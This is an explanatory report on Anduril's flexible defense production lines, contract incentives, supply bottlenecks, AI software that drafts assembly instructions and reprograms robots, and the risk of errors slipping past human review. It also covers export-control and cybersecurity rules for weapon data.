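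The products must have enough in common for this to work, so Anduril tries to adapt the products as well as the line. Brose said that the company would use common commercial tools wherever practical and redesign products to remove parts that need special equipment. This could work well for drones and missiles that all have screwed-together airframes. Building a small drone and a section of a submarine on the same line would be much harder, even if engineers redesigned both.

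Manual lines like Anduril's are already highly reconfigurable, so the engineers' planning makes up a larger part of what each change costs.

### How contracts affect the incentive

A company has less reason to invest in a better production line if its customer keeps the savings. Suppose a missile costs $100,000 to build. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the company's approved costs plus a fee, say $10,000. If a better line cuts the cost to $80,000, the government saves $20,000 and the company still earns $10,000. The company may earn less on the next contract, since negotiators usually base the fee on the expected cost.

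Under a fixed-price contract at $110,000, the same improvement would triple the company's profit to $30,000 per missile. But if the cost rose to $130,000, the company would lose $20,000 on each one.

Brose argued that older defense companies like products that are difficult to build, partly because cost-plus contracts let them charge the extra cost to the government. He works for a competitor, but cost-plus contracts do create that incentive. They also have a purpose, since few companies would accept a fixed price for developing something that might prove impossible. CSIS notes that the Pentagon has mostly used fixed-price contracts for the new low-cost munitions, which gives Anduril and its rivals a strong reason to make production cheaper.

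Fixed prices can also discourage design changes. A company that has agreed to deliver 1,000 missiles for $110,000 each has good reason to make a change that saves money, but much less reason to add a better antenna that costs $3,000 and requires new fixtures, even if the antenna would help the missile survive jamming. If the government asks for the change, the two sides have to negotiate a new price. Under a cost-plus contract, the company could bill the government for the extra cost.

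Outcome-based payment might solve this problem. For example, the government could pay more for missiles that get through the latest jamming in regular tests, and leave the choice of antenna to the manufacturer. The company would then profit from keeping its design up to date. Choosing a good test is difficult, because a company will design its missile to pass whatever test the government sets, and a real enemy may do something else.

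### What the Pentagon has asked for

The Pentagon adopted an Acquisition Transformation Strategy in November 2025 that aims to get weapons to the military faster. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in March 2026, a Pentagon official described rebuilding the defense industry as a central part of that strategy and of the new National Defense Strategy.

The demands became more urgent after the war with Iran. On 5 August the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave companies 21 days to submit plans for faster deliveries or higher output, according to *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans for ‘significantly faster’ weapons* (Oliverio, 2026). "Years-long development cycles are not acceptable," he wrote. The Pentagon has also signed framework agreements of up to seven years with missile makers, promising steady purchases so that the companies will invest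 in factories.

These measures mostly concern capacity. Feinberg asked for specific investments and larger facilities, and a company could meet that request with a huge line that builds only one type of missile. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also doubts how much reforms achieve. It notes in its 2026 assessment of weapons programs that the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier reforms with similar aims, and that slow, step-by-step development continued.

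### What else limits output

A production line that can switch products quickly is still limited by its supply of parts. If a factory can assemble 40 missiles a month but receives only 25 rocket motors, it will deliver 25 missiles, and faster planning or assembly won't change that.

Rocket motors are scarce. The number of American companies making large solid-fuel motors for missiles fell from six to two between 1995 and 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026). Anduril and several others have since entered the market, but they often need the same suppliers. Only one company in the United States makes ammonium perchlorate, a main ingredient of the fuel, and some nozzles take seven to ten months to arrive. Chris Kubasik, chief executive of the motor maker L3Harris, said that new competitors would have to join the back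 of the line for parts. He has an obvious interest in discouraging them, but in *Slow Burn* (2026), an independent survey of the industry, Hoffmann also warns that new motor makers add real diversity only if they qualify their motors and don't depend on the same supply chains.

The supply of explosives has similar weak points. In October 2025, an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee killed 16 people and leveled a building. The company supplied explosive materials to the rocket-motor industry, including both established American manufacturers.

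Certification can take longer than changing a production line. An engineer at the motor maker Nammo told Breaking Defense that replacing one ingredient can require retesting the fuel, then possibly the motor and the entire missile. Helicon, which wants to become the second supplier of a binder used in most solid rocket motors, expects to need 18 months to two years before it can deliver any. Russia avoids much of this delay with its Geran drones by letting factories modify them without lengthy approval. American rules treat a weapon in service as a finished product and require formal proposals for changes. CSIS acknowledges that most of these rules have defensible reasons. Inspection after a design change protects the people who will handle the weapon.

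Uncertain orders discourage companies from expanding. A framework agreement doesn't provide money until Congress approves the funding. The Pentagon requested 3,203 Patriot interceptors for fiscal year 2027, but 92% of them depended on a separate spending bill whose prospects were unclear in August, according to CSIS. This uncertainty affects smaller companies most. Helicon was waiting for a $15 million Pentagon contract for its new factory because budget disputes had delayed the award.

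Skilled labor is short too. The Pentagon testified in March that more than 400,000 defense manufacturing jobs were unfilled. A July 2026 GAO report shows how this affects production and contains the best independent evidence that the problem Arda works on is real. GAO studied the Conventional Prompt Strike missile, a hypersonic weapon that Lockheed Martin assembles for the Navy. Lockheed could build at most six or seven a year, although the program needed 12. Navy and Army officials said the work instructions were too complex for the average worker, because they read like engineering specifications and many workers had recently left high school or vocational school. New employees needed about a year before they could work independently.

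Clearer instructions would probably have helped those workers, and Arda's and Dirac's software drafts such instructions. But GAO also found missing parts, contaminated coating material, high staff turnover and skipped quality checks, and it didn't estimate in its report how much each problem reduced output. Workers sometimes had to take half-built missiles apart because a kit was incomplete. Lockheed has started to revise the instructions and told DefenseScoop that it was improving its production processes (*GAO*, 2026). A rise in output after the instructions improve would be much better evidence for products like Arda's than another report of time saved on desk work.

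Anduril's executives say good design eases several of these limits. Brose said Anduril could make nearly 90% of its products from commercially available components and materials. For one test missile, the company used a heated pressing process that other manufacturers use for fiberglass bathtubs, so many more suppliers could make the airframe. For Fury, engineers chose ordinary fasteners instead of complex bonding, which requires special training. In June Brose compared this approach with the Second World War, when factories relied on quickly trained workers rather than master welders (Stassis, 2026, *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper*).

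This answer works well for labor and many ordinary parts, but less well for rocket motors and explosives, which have few commercial equivalents. A ground-launched cruise missile usually needs a small rocket booster, and every missile with a warhead needs explosives. Brose excluded explosive materials from the planned factory because they require separate handling.

Anduril is also trying to expand the supply of motors. Bret Perry, who leads growth for its rocket-motor business, told Breaking Defense that Anduril's engineers had taught a nozzle supplier to make motor cases after noticing it already had suitable machinery. Anduril has since fired motors with those cases. The company also bought mixers that process a large batch of fuel in minutes instead of hours, according to Reuters' *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts to speed weapons*. But Reuters reported in July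 that none of the new companies had expanded enough to replace the established manufacturers. The 1,000 Barracudas due in 2027 will be an important test of whether Anduril's simpler designs avoid the shortages.

Some of these shortages come partly from production-line problems at other companies. After L3Harris paid for new tooling at a supplier of motor cases, the supplier's monthly output rose elevenfold, according to Breaking Defense. The nozzle supplier that learned to make cases did something close to reconfiguring its factory. Faster planning might therefore help a small supplier more than it helps Anduril, if the supplier could afford the software.

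A line that can change also loses less output when parts run short. The imaginary factory that gets 25 motors a month could build 15 more missiles if it had the motors. If its workers can build only that missile, they will be idle for more than a third of the month. If the factory can switch them quickly to a propeller-driven drone that needs no rocket motor, it will deliver some drones in addition to the 25 missiles.

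## Why are Anduril's lines mostly manual, and could robots be reprogrammed as quickly?

At Arsenal-1, Anduril's new factory in Ohio, people assemble the uncrewed Fury jet with almost no help from robots. Anduril's managers chose this because they expect to change the line often and think automation would make that harder. Arda hopes to remove that difficulty by having AI agents reprogram the robots.

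### How Arsenal-1 builds the Fury

Anduril announced the start of production of Fury, which the Air Force calls the FQ-44A, on 23 March 2026 and showed the first finished aircraft 126 days later, on 27 July. Between those dates, the Air Force ordered both Fury and a competing aircraft from General Atomics into production, according to Quwa's *Anduril Rolls First Ohio-Built FQ-44A Fury Off the Arsenal-1 Line* (2026).

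A Fury has about 5,000 kinds of parts and passes through 22 stations with roughly equal workloads. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory* (2026) lists the work at each:

| Stations | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Basic structure |
| 5–11 | Hydraulics, fuel system and electronics |
| 12–19 | Landing gear, then wings and engine |
| 20–22 | Testing |

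With one shift of workers, each aircraft moves to the next station every five working days. A year has about 250 working days, so the line can finish about 50 aircraft:

250 days ÷ 5 days per aircraft = 50 aircraft

Anduril says three shifts could build 150 aircraft a year. John Malone, who runs Fury production, said that with three shifts an aircraft would move every day and six hours, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). That pace would produce 200 a year if the line never stopped, so the 150 figure may allow for delays.

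These are capacities, and actual output is less clear. Anduril doesn't appear to have published a count since the first aircraft. Cushman reports in *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production* that Keith Flynn, Anduril's head of production, said the whole company would make 15 times as many units in 2026 as in 2025. That total covers new products as well as old ones, so it could consist mostly of small drones.

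One shift may be enough for some time. The Air Force wants at least 150 of these aircraft by 2030, shared between the two makers. If Anduril builds half, it needs to deliver fewer than 20 a year. The Air Force has since said it intends to have 500 ready for combat by 2032, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. Half of that would still average about 40 a year.

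About 30 workers, trained in California, launched the line. The factory had about 140 employees in July and more than 300 by 19 October, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026), although Anduril had expected only 250 by the end of the year. The buildings were less advanced in July, when the main hangar was unfinished and the second building was an empty shell, as WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) reported.

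Anduril has kept the line easy to rearrange. It avoids what its managers call "monuments", meaning large cranes, test rigs and other equipment that can't move. Power and other utilities come from rails above the stations, so workers can move a station without digging up the floor. Grimm told Cushman that Anduril could double the line, shrink it, or move it over to make room for another product beside it.

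### Why Anduril left out the robots

Malone worked at Tesla while it was trying to ramp up production of the Model 3, its first mass-market car. He told Breaking Defense that Elon Musk had planned to automate everything, that this "really threatened the ramp", and that Tesla ended up building cars in a tent in the parking lot. He now advises his team to question automation, especially early on, because the first months of production usually show which steps are worth automating.

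The Fury line has already changed in ways that support him. The aircraft rides on a custom cart until it can stand on its own landing gear, and workers' complaints led Anduril to build three versions of the cart. Anduril is also dropping an adhesive that workers had trouble applying correctly. If the company had bought a robot to apply it, it would soon have no use for that robot. Malone said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) that a massive robot for installing wings would be very hard to change later.

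Tesla's experience is only a rough guide because Tesla builds at a much larger scale. A robot in a Tesla factory can repeat its task on thousands of cars a week, while the wing-installing robot would work on one Fury a week if Anduril ran a single shift. Anduril therefore has even less reason to automate early than Tesla had.

Uncertain demand was another reason for caution about automation. Anduril started training the launch team in the summer of 2025 and opened the line in March 2026, but the Air Force didn't order production until June. If General Atomics had won the whole order, Anduril could have moved its workers and much of its equipment to another product, but expensive automation is harder to reuse. The supermarket chain Kroger announced in 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses. Tom Andersson, a warehouse automation expert, explained in The Irish Times'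 *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* (2026) that robotic warehouses need a minimum amount of work to make money and can take three years to plan, so a bad forecast is costly.

People also cope better with late parts. If a fuel valve hasn't arrived, a technician can do other work and fit the valve further down the line. A conventional robot can do this only if someone has programmed it for both places.

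Manual work has its own problems, as the adhesive shows, and Anduril plans to automate some of it. Malone named painting, small sub-assemblies and moving the aircraft between stations as likely candidates. Automating these would not require the rest of the line to stay fixed. Anduril plans far more automation at Arsenal-2, its shipyard near Baltimore, which American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes as highly automated. Anduril has a $2.9 billion Navy contract for the submarine work there, and the submarines' design is well established, so it can be much more confident about what the machines will need to make.

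### Why Arda started with instructions for people

A manual line needs a lot of written guidance. At first, Fury technicians follow each aircraft through all 22 stations and learn to build the whole aircraft. As production grows, Anduril assigns newcomers to one or two stations, and eventually to just one. Malone said a specialized technician has to know only two and a half days' worth of work. Someone who has never seen the rest of the aircraft depends more on good instructions, and a factory that grew from 140 employees to more than 300 in three months has many such people.

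Arda could therefore sell Anduril something useful without any robots. People can start using its instructions as soon as an engineer approves them, and they don't need to be told to stop if a part jams. Starting with people gave Arda an easier technical problem and a year of contact with a real factory.

Neither company has said that Anduril uses the assistant on the Fury line, though that would be an obvious place for it. Arda seems to have had little to do with the original plan for building the aircraft, since the launch team was probably already in training when the companies started working together. Anduril may still use the assistant for later changes to the Fury, or for the missiles and interceptors it planned to start making at Arsenal-1 by the end of 2026.

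### What it takes to change an automated station

Arda's main argument for working on robots is McGrew's comparison of one day for a person with three to six months for automation. Nexithon Technologies also gives a figure of three to six months, but for automating a station for the first time, which it says can cost close to $1 million. McGrew was talking about changing existing automation, which should usually be quicker because the robot, its power supply and its safety fence are already there.

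Other companies that sell flexible robots describe the same problem. Mbodi AI's founder says in GRASP Lab's *Mbodi AI’s Approach to Scalable Automation* that custom systems can take months to install, and that even minor changes require more engineering and costly downtime. These companies benefit from making older automation look slow, but their accounts are plausible given how much has to change.

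The longer battery tray can illustrate the work. Suppose a robot arm picks up the tray, lowers it into an upturned drone and drives the screws. When the designer lengthens the tray and adds two screws, engineers have to revisit almost everything the robot does:

- **Layout of the cell.** The cell is the area containing the robot, its parts and its fence. The arm may not reach the new screws, and the longer tray may hit the rack that holds the batteries. Software can find both problems in a simulation, but someone has to move the rack.
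- **Gripper and parts feeder.** A gripper that holds only the middle of the tray may let the ends sag. Software can help design wider fingers, but a workshop still has to make them. The feeder that presents trays to the robot also needs wider slots.
- **Motion.** The robot needs a path that keeps the tray clear of the cable and turns the screwdriver at the right angle. This is mostly a calculation, so software can save a lot of time here.
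- **Sensing.** A camera has to find six holes instead of four, and a force sensor has to distinguish a seated tray from a jammed one. Engineers can use simulated images to prepare the software, but they need real trays to find out how glare or a burr on the metal affects it.
- **Calibration.** The robot's model of the cell has to match the real positions of the arm, camera and cradle. An error of a millimeter or two can make a screw miss its hole. Software can calculate the correction once the robot has measured some reference points.
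- **Safety checks.** An engineer has to confirm that the robot stops when someone opens the gate and that the new gripper can't drop a battery. Software can prepare the list of checks, but people should test the real machine.
- **Trial runs.** The factory has to build enough units to trust the result.

How much time better software could save depends on how the work divides among these tasks. The numbers below are invented, but they total 80 working days, or about four months, which is within McGrew's range.

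| Task | Conventional method | With better software |
|---|---|---|
| Cell layout | 5 days | 1 day |
| Gripper and feeder | 30 days | 20 days |
| Motion | 15 days | 1 day |
| Sensing | 10 days | 3 days |
| Calibration | 5 days | 2 days |
| Safety checks | 5 days | 4 days |
| Trial runs | 10 days | 7 days |
| **Total** | **80 days** | **38 days** |

In this example, software cuts the time needed to program the robot's motions by more than 90%, but the whole change still takes almost eight weeks. More than half of that time goes to making and fitting the gripper and feeder. If the old ones could handle the longer tray, the change would take 18 days. To cut it to a few days, Arda's customers would probably need grippers that adapt to many shapes, as well as good software. Some tasks could also overlap. For example, engineers could work on sensing while the workshop makes the gripper.

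Installing a robot can take far longer than programming it. Futures Forum (2025) reports that a robot from GrayMatter, a company that automates sanding and other surface work, can scan a new part, plan a path and start work in under a minute. Installing the system still takes two to four months, compared with more than 18 for traditional automation. These are promotional figures, but it is encouraging for Arda that a new part may need only a minute of planning once GrayMatter's robot is running, as long as the tool stays the same. Assembly is harder because the robot has to hold different parts and fit them together precisely.

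Some companies prefer to have workers teach the robot. At Standard Bots, a person guides the arm through a task by hand or by remote control, and an AI model learns from the recordings, according to MarketScale. This method could supply details missing from the design files, as could the video model that the Wall Street Journal described in March.

McGrew's one-day figure for people fits an experienced worker learning a revised step, but new equipment takes much longer. Anduril needed about eight weeks to build each new version of the Fury cart. If a design change requires a new cart, the manual line has to wait for it too, and the difference between people and robots is much smaller than McGrew's comparison suggests.

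### How fast and reliable robots need to be

AI agents have started to program robots with little human help, at least in laboratories. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes ENPIRE, a system in which Nvidia's robotics researchers gave coding agents robot arms, computing power and a generous budget for running the AI models. The agents worked out how to train the robots to cut zip ties and push graphics processors into narrow sockets on circuit boards.

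This is close to what Arda wants its agents to do. Instructions for people are hard to test automatically, but an agent that controls a robot can try a movement, check whether the part went in, revise the program and repeat the process all night. These tests are slower than software tests, and a failed attempt can bend a connector, so testing on missile parts could become expensive.

A successful demonstration also doesn't show that a robot is ready for a production line, partly because the robot may be too slow. In March 2025 a founder of Dyna Robotics, which makes AI-controlled robot arms, told Fortune (2025) that the models behind such robots ran at about 10–30% of human efficiency. Fitting the battery tray on the seven-task drone line takes a person six minutes, so it would take such a robot between 20 minutes and an hour. A robot at 30% could just keep up with the line's 20-minute takt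 time if it did nothing else, while one at 10% would need two others to share the work.

That estimate is more than a year and a half old, and newer robots are probably faster. A slow robot can also work longer hours. At 30% of human speed, a robot working three shifts does 90% of what a person does in one. Scaringe told Big Technology that manufacturers would "absolutely" pay $50,000 a year for a robot that works three shifts. At that price, even a robot slower than a person could be worthwhile on a task that nobody else is waiting for.

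Reliability may be the harder requirement, because small failure rates add up over many actions. Suppose each automated station performs ten actions, such as placing a tray or driving a screw, and a line has seven stations. If failures are independent, the share of drones that get through without human help is the success rate of one action multiplied by itself once for every action:

| Success rate per action | No help needed at one station | No help needed on the whole line |
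|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would do well in a demonstration, but on this line it would need a person's help with about half of the drones. People also make mistakes, but a worker who drops a screw usually notices and picks it up. A robot's ability to detect and fix its own failures therefore matters as much as how often it succeeds on the first attempt.

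Proving that a robot is reliable also takes time. A factory needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At 30 seconds per attempt, that takes 25 hours. That is short enough for Arda's goal of updating a line within days, but only if the first version works. If the robot fails on attempt 2,000 and engineers change the program, they have to restart the count.

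On a line like Fury's, a robot's speed hardly matters, since each station has 40 working hours per aircraft. But a technician may do dozens of different tasks in that time and not repeat any until the next aircraft arrives, so programming a robot for each task would rarely be worthwhile today. If agents could do the programming cheaply, even a slow robot might be useful. Its reliability would still take a long time to establish in production. At 50 aircraft a year, a robot that installs engines would need 60 years to install 3,000, so engineers would have to test it in simulation and on dummy engines.

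### Arda's plan for automated lines

Arda's robot-programming agents are still a prototype. The company wants customers to be able to update an automated line within days of a design change, but Nexithon Technologies notes that Arda has not said when this will be possible. McGrew has the more ambitious goal of reprogramming robots as quickly as people can be retrained, which he estimates takes one day.

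The agents could start from the existing assembly plan and update only the robot actions that a design change affects. This may be why Arda built the planning software first. The plan would still lack details such as how hard to push the connector.

Nexithon Technologies points out that engineers also have to be able to check the robot programs faster than they could write them. It proposes a sensible test, in which a customer would run a revised design through a reprogrammed automated line in under a week. The test would be most informative if the revision needed a new grip or an extra part, since moving one screw hole by a few millimeters would be much easier.

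Arda competes with Intrinsic, a well-funded robotics software company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Intrinsic formed a joint venture with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn in 2025. It has also organized a contest in which ten finalists run their software on a real industrial robot cell at its California headquarters. Contests like this could provide better evidence than companies' own demonstrations because every entrant uses the same equipment.

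### Would automation bring factory jobs to the United States?

McGrew says it would, and gives smartphones as an example. The United States assembles hardly any, so a new American factory would create some jobs even if robots did most of the work. A Texas factory might need only 1,000 people to replace an Asian one that employs 10,000. The United States would then gain 1,000 jobs, though there would be 9,000 fewer worldwide.

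This argument is strongest for products that American companies can't currently make at a competitive price. Evan Beard, the chief executive of Standard Bots, told Fortt Knox that Chinese manufacturers quote prices six to ten times lower for parts, largely because they use far more robots. Beard has an interest in that explanation because he sells robots, and wages and suppliers must account for some of the difference. But if he is even partly right, American factories that don't automate will lose orders and jobs anyway. Foxconn's plans also fit McGrew's argument. The company said in 2025 that it would use robots at a new Houston plant that makes server racks for Nvidia (Fortune, 2025), so at least one large manufacturer is automating work as it brings it to the United States.

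Labor shortages strengthen the case. Automation World's *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem* cites an estimate by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute that the United States could need 3.8 million manufacturing workers by 2033 and may be unable to find 1.9 million of them. A robot doesn't put anyone out of work if it does a job nobody has applied for. Automation also creates maintenance jobs. A Georgia company that builds automated warehouses started leasing out its own mechanics after finding that its customers couldn't run the warehouses, and it is hiring 300 more service technicians this year. Those jobs require different skills, though, so they may not go to the assembly workers whom robots replace.

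Other executives expect robots to replace workers on a large scale. Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, predicts that robots will take over most factory jobs within five to ten years (Maruccia, *Arm CEO says physical AI will replace most factory workers*). Scaringe thinks advanced robots could do all 7,000 human jobs at Rivian's plant, which already has 6,000 robots, but expects the transition to take decades. Both men have a commercial interest in robots, so their timelines deserve skepticism, but not everyone selling this technology promises more jobs.

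Higher sales don't guarantee more jobs either. The Irish Times reports that Walmart's annual revenue grew by more than $150 billion over five years while its headcount fell slightly. Walmart is a retailer, and inflation accounts for part of the growth, so the comparison with manufacturing is loose. But if automation halves the labor in each product, a factory has to make twice as many to keep everyone employed.

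McGrew's claim is therefore plausible for smartphones and other products that would otherwise be made abroad, but much weaker for factories that already exist. It also becomes weaker as the technology improves. He has said he wants to make possible "a fully automated version of Shenzhen in West Texas". That would need builders, technicians and suppliers, but far fewer assembly workers than Shenzhen, the Chinese center of electronics manufacturing.

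Arsenal-1 belongs to the second group, since Anduril would almost certainly build American weapons in the United States with or without robots. The company has promised Ohio 4,008 jobs there by 2035. *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the company could receive $310 million in grants and more than $450 million in tax credits in return. That comes to about $190,000 per job. A manual factory makes the promise easier to keep. If robots later halved the assembly work per aircraft, Anduril would have to sell many more weapons or find other work for its employees to reach 4,008 jobs.

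## What can go wrong when AI drafts the instructions for building weapons?

An error in a work instruction can end up in every unit that a factory builds from it. Nobody has publicly reported such an error from Arda's assistant, so the example below is hypothetical and uses the imaginary drone with the longer battery tray.

### How a wrong torque value could reach a finished drone

Suppose the old tray's four screws went into plastic inserts and needed a torque of 0.8 newton-meters, while the longer tray's six screws go into metal and need 1.2. The folder the agent reads still contains both versions of the drawing, and the agent takes the torque from the old one.

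The agent writes 0.8 in the instructions. It also writes the quality check, which now accepts any reading between 0.7 and 0.9. Several people and machines will handle the drone after this, and each has some chance of noticing the error:

| Stage | Would catch it | Would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Software that compares the draft with a torque recorded in the PLM data | Software that only checks that every screw has a torque |
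| Engineer's review | An engineer who opens the current drawing | An engineer who reads only the draft, where 0.8 looks normal |
| Assembly | A worker who knows that the inserts are now metal | A worker who remembers 0.8 from the old tray |
| Inspection | An inspector who works from the drawing | An inspector who works from the agent's quality check |
| Test | A shaking test long enough to loosen the screws | The connection test, which checks only the electrical connection |

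If the error gets through every stage, the drone flies normally until the battery works loose, perhaps 30 flights later. A bigger error, such as 12 newton-meters, would do less harm because the worker would ruin the first screw and stop.

The faulty quality check is the worst part of the mistake. Suppose the engineer's review catches 80% of errors like this one, inspection catches 90% of the rest, and testing catches half of what remains. Out of 1,000 errors, 200 get past the review, 20 get past inspection, and 10 get past testing. But if the inspection limits come from the same faulty draft, inspection catches none of them and 100 reach customers. A factory can avoid this by having someone take the limits from the drawing without looking at the agent's draft.

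Skipped checks are harder to spot than wrong numbers. When the agent moves the connection test from the fourth station to the fifth, it might delete the test from one page without adding it to the other. Neither page would look wrong, and the MES would show that workers had completed every listed check. The engineer would be much more likely to notice if the software showed the old and new plans side by side, with the deleted line in red.

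People make these mistakes too. An engineer who copies a change into six manuals could easily leave the old torque value in one of them, and an agent might be more consistent. Neither Anduril nor Arda has published error rates for either method, but Anduril probably has useful data. The duties in its job advertisement *Quality Director* include keeping scorecards of defect rates, warranty returns and first-pass yield, which is the share of units that pass inspection without rework. Comparing those scores for plans written by engineers and plans drafted by the agent would show whether the agent makes quality better or worse.

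### Configuration control and first article inspection

Configuration control is the set of procedures that keeps a product's design, parts and documents consistent with one another. An engineer who wants to change the tray files a request that describes the change, lists the affected documents and identifies the first drone that will get it. Designers, manufacturing engineers and quality staff then approve or reject the request. Anduril has a process of this kind, since it has advertised for a *Configuration Analyst* to help engineers submit change requests and to keep changes traceable.

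Good configuration control might have prevented the torque error. Approving the new drawing should withdraw the old one, so an agent that could read only approved, current documents would never read the old value of 0.8. This is probably the cheapest protection, but it depends on the factory keeping its files in order.

Under many US defense contracts, the government, as the customer, also has to approve major changes, such as those that affect safety, performance or whether old and new parts are interchangeable. The company can usually make minor changes without that approval. Faster drafting can get the paperwork to the government sooner, but it doesn't shorten the review.

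First article inspection is a check of one of the first units a factory builds with its normal production methods. AS9102, the aerospace industry's standard for it, requires the inspector to list every requirement in the design, including dimensions, materials and tests, and to record the result for each. Because the list comes from the design rather than the work instructions, the inspection has a good chance of catching the torque error if the drawing specifies the torque and the inspector has the current version.

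After a change, the maker has to repeat the parts of the inspection that the change affects. Under AS9102, the triggers include:

- a design change that affects the product's fit, form or function
- a new supplier, process, inspection method, factory location, tool or material, if it could affect any of those
- a change to the program of a computer-controlled machine
- a gap of two years in production.

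The longer tray counts as a design change. An inspector would have to check the tray, its six screws, the radio bracket and probably the battery connection again, but not the wings. Moving the bracket to another station could require a partial inspection even if the design stayed the same, because it changes the process. An agent that makes replanning almost effortless could therefore create a lot of inspection work. Five small improvements made in separate weeks might need five partial inspections, but might need only one if they were made together.

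The standard applies only when a contract or a company's own quality system requires it, and it generally doesn't cover prototypes. It also involves checking very few units, so it could miss an occasional problem, such as an assembly order that lets the tray pinch the cable on one drone in fifty.

These safeguards set a minimum time for each change. Suppose a simple change takes 10 hours of writing, 2 of engineering review, 8 for approval and 6 for the partial inspection, or 26 hours in total. With the assistant, the writing takes 15 minutes and the total falls to 16.25 hours, a saving of 37.5%. Halving the engineer's review would save only one more hour and would weaken the first human check on the draft. To go faster still, Anduril should look at the approval and inspection steps, where software can already do some of the clerical work, such as numbering every requirement on a drawing for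 the inspector.

In Anduril's testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Brose criticized the government's verification, certification and testing as slow and onerous. His complaint is reasonable when one new ingredient means retesting a whole missile, but much weaker when applied to rechecking six screws, which takes hours and could prevent a recall.

### How well do people catch errors in AI drafts?

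Engineers review each step of the assistant's work, so a lot depends on how good people are at this kind of review. Nobody appears to have published a study of engineers checking AI-written assembly plans, so the closest evidence comes from other jobs.

The study of software developers by He and colleagues is the most relevant to a rising volume of work to review. As AI increased the number of code changes, people reviewed a smaller share of them and commented on fewer. But some changes may not have needed a comment, and the study didn't measure how many errors reviewers missed.

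A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how well doctors catch errors in AI advice. It randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the second about 73%. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone did not solve the problem. The trial was small, and a useful assistant would make errors in far fewer than half of cases.

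Beck and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labeling task. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong became less engaged and accepted more of the wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. This matters for Arda because an engineer who can correct a wrong torque value by telling the agent "use the current drawing" has less reason to let it pass than one who must edit six pages by hand.

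Better drafts could also make reviewers worse at catching errors. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a tool among other objects. They missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. If the same rates held for process plans, and an assistant improved from 50 errors per 100 plans to one, the number of missed errors would fall from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 plans. The factory would be much safer overall, but the engineer would be more likely to miss any error that remained, and managers might not notice that the review had become a weaker safeguard.

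Anduril could measure how often its engineers catch errors in the AI's drafts. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. A factory could similarly plant a few known errors in drafts, such as a wrong torque or a missing test. It would need a very reliable way to remove any that the engineer missed, so that none reached the factory floor. If engineers caught 19 out of 20, Anduril would have good reason to trust its review, but if they caught only 12, it would know to slow down or add another check.

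### Who may see the data?

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of the weapons and military equipment on a US government list. They also control technical data, which includes the information needed to design, build, assemble, test or repair those items. A missile's CAD file and assembly instructions are both technical data, so the rules can apply to what the assistant reads and what it writes.

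A company generally needs a license or an exemption to send technical data abroad. Showing that data to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, unless the person is a permanent resident or has certain kinds of protection, such as asylum. If an engineer at Arda helped fix the agent's plan for a missile, Anduril would have to know that the engineer was allowed to see the plan.

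Under ITAR, cloud storage is easier to arrange than cloud AI. A company can store unclassified technical data on an ordinary cloud service without this counting as an export if strong encryption protects the data all the way from sender to recipient and the cloud provider has no key. The company also has to keep the data out of certain countries, including China and Russia. But an AI model normally has to process a drawing unencrypted to do anything useful with it, so the encryption rule is little help. The company then has to control where the model runs and who can see its inputs and records.

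This is simplest with models that run on Anduril's own computers, but the makers of frontier models rarely hand over copies. Large cloud companies offer some frontier models in separate data centers with restricted staff, which they operate for US government work. Other makers of factory software have used such arrangements. Instrumental (2024), which sells AI for finding manufacturing faults, opened a separate version of its service for defense customers in Amazon's GovCloud. According to D2P Magazine, Dirac's software at Anduril runs in an ITAR-compliant cloud environment that Anduril hosts.

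Defense contractors also have to meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's program for checking that they protect sensitive information. Machina Labs, which makes robotic metal-forming systems and has reached the second of CMMC's three levels, says the certification is meant to safeguard controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but still needs protection. Many weapon drawings fall into this category. The second level has 110 security requirements, including rules on who can log in and how the company records access. Depending on the contract, a company either assesses itself or hires an approved outside assessor. The Pentagon began adding CMMC to contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years.

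A cloud service that stores this information for a contractor must meet the federal security standard FedRAMP Moderate or an equivalent. An engineer who pasted a drawing into an ordinary chatbot account could therefore break the rules even if the chatbot gave a correct answer and nobody else saw the drawing.

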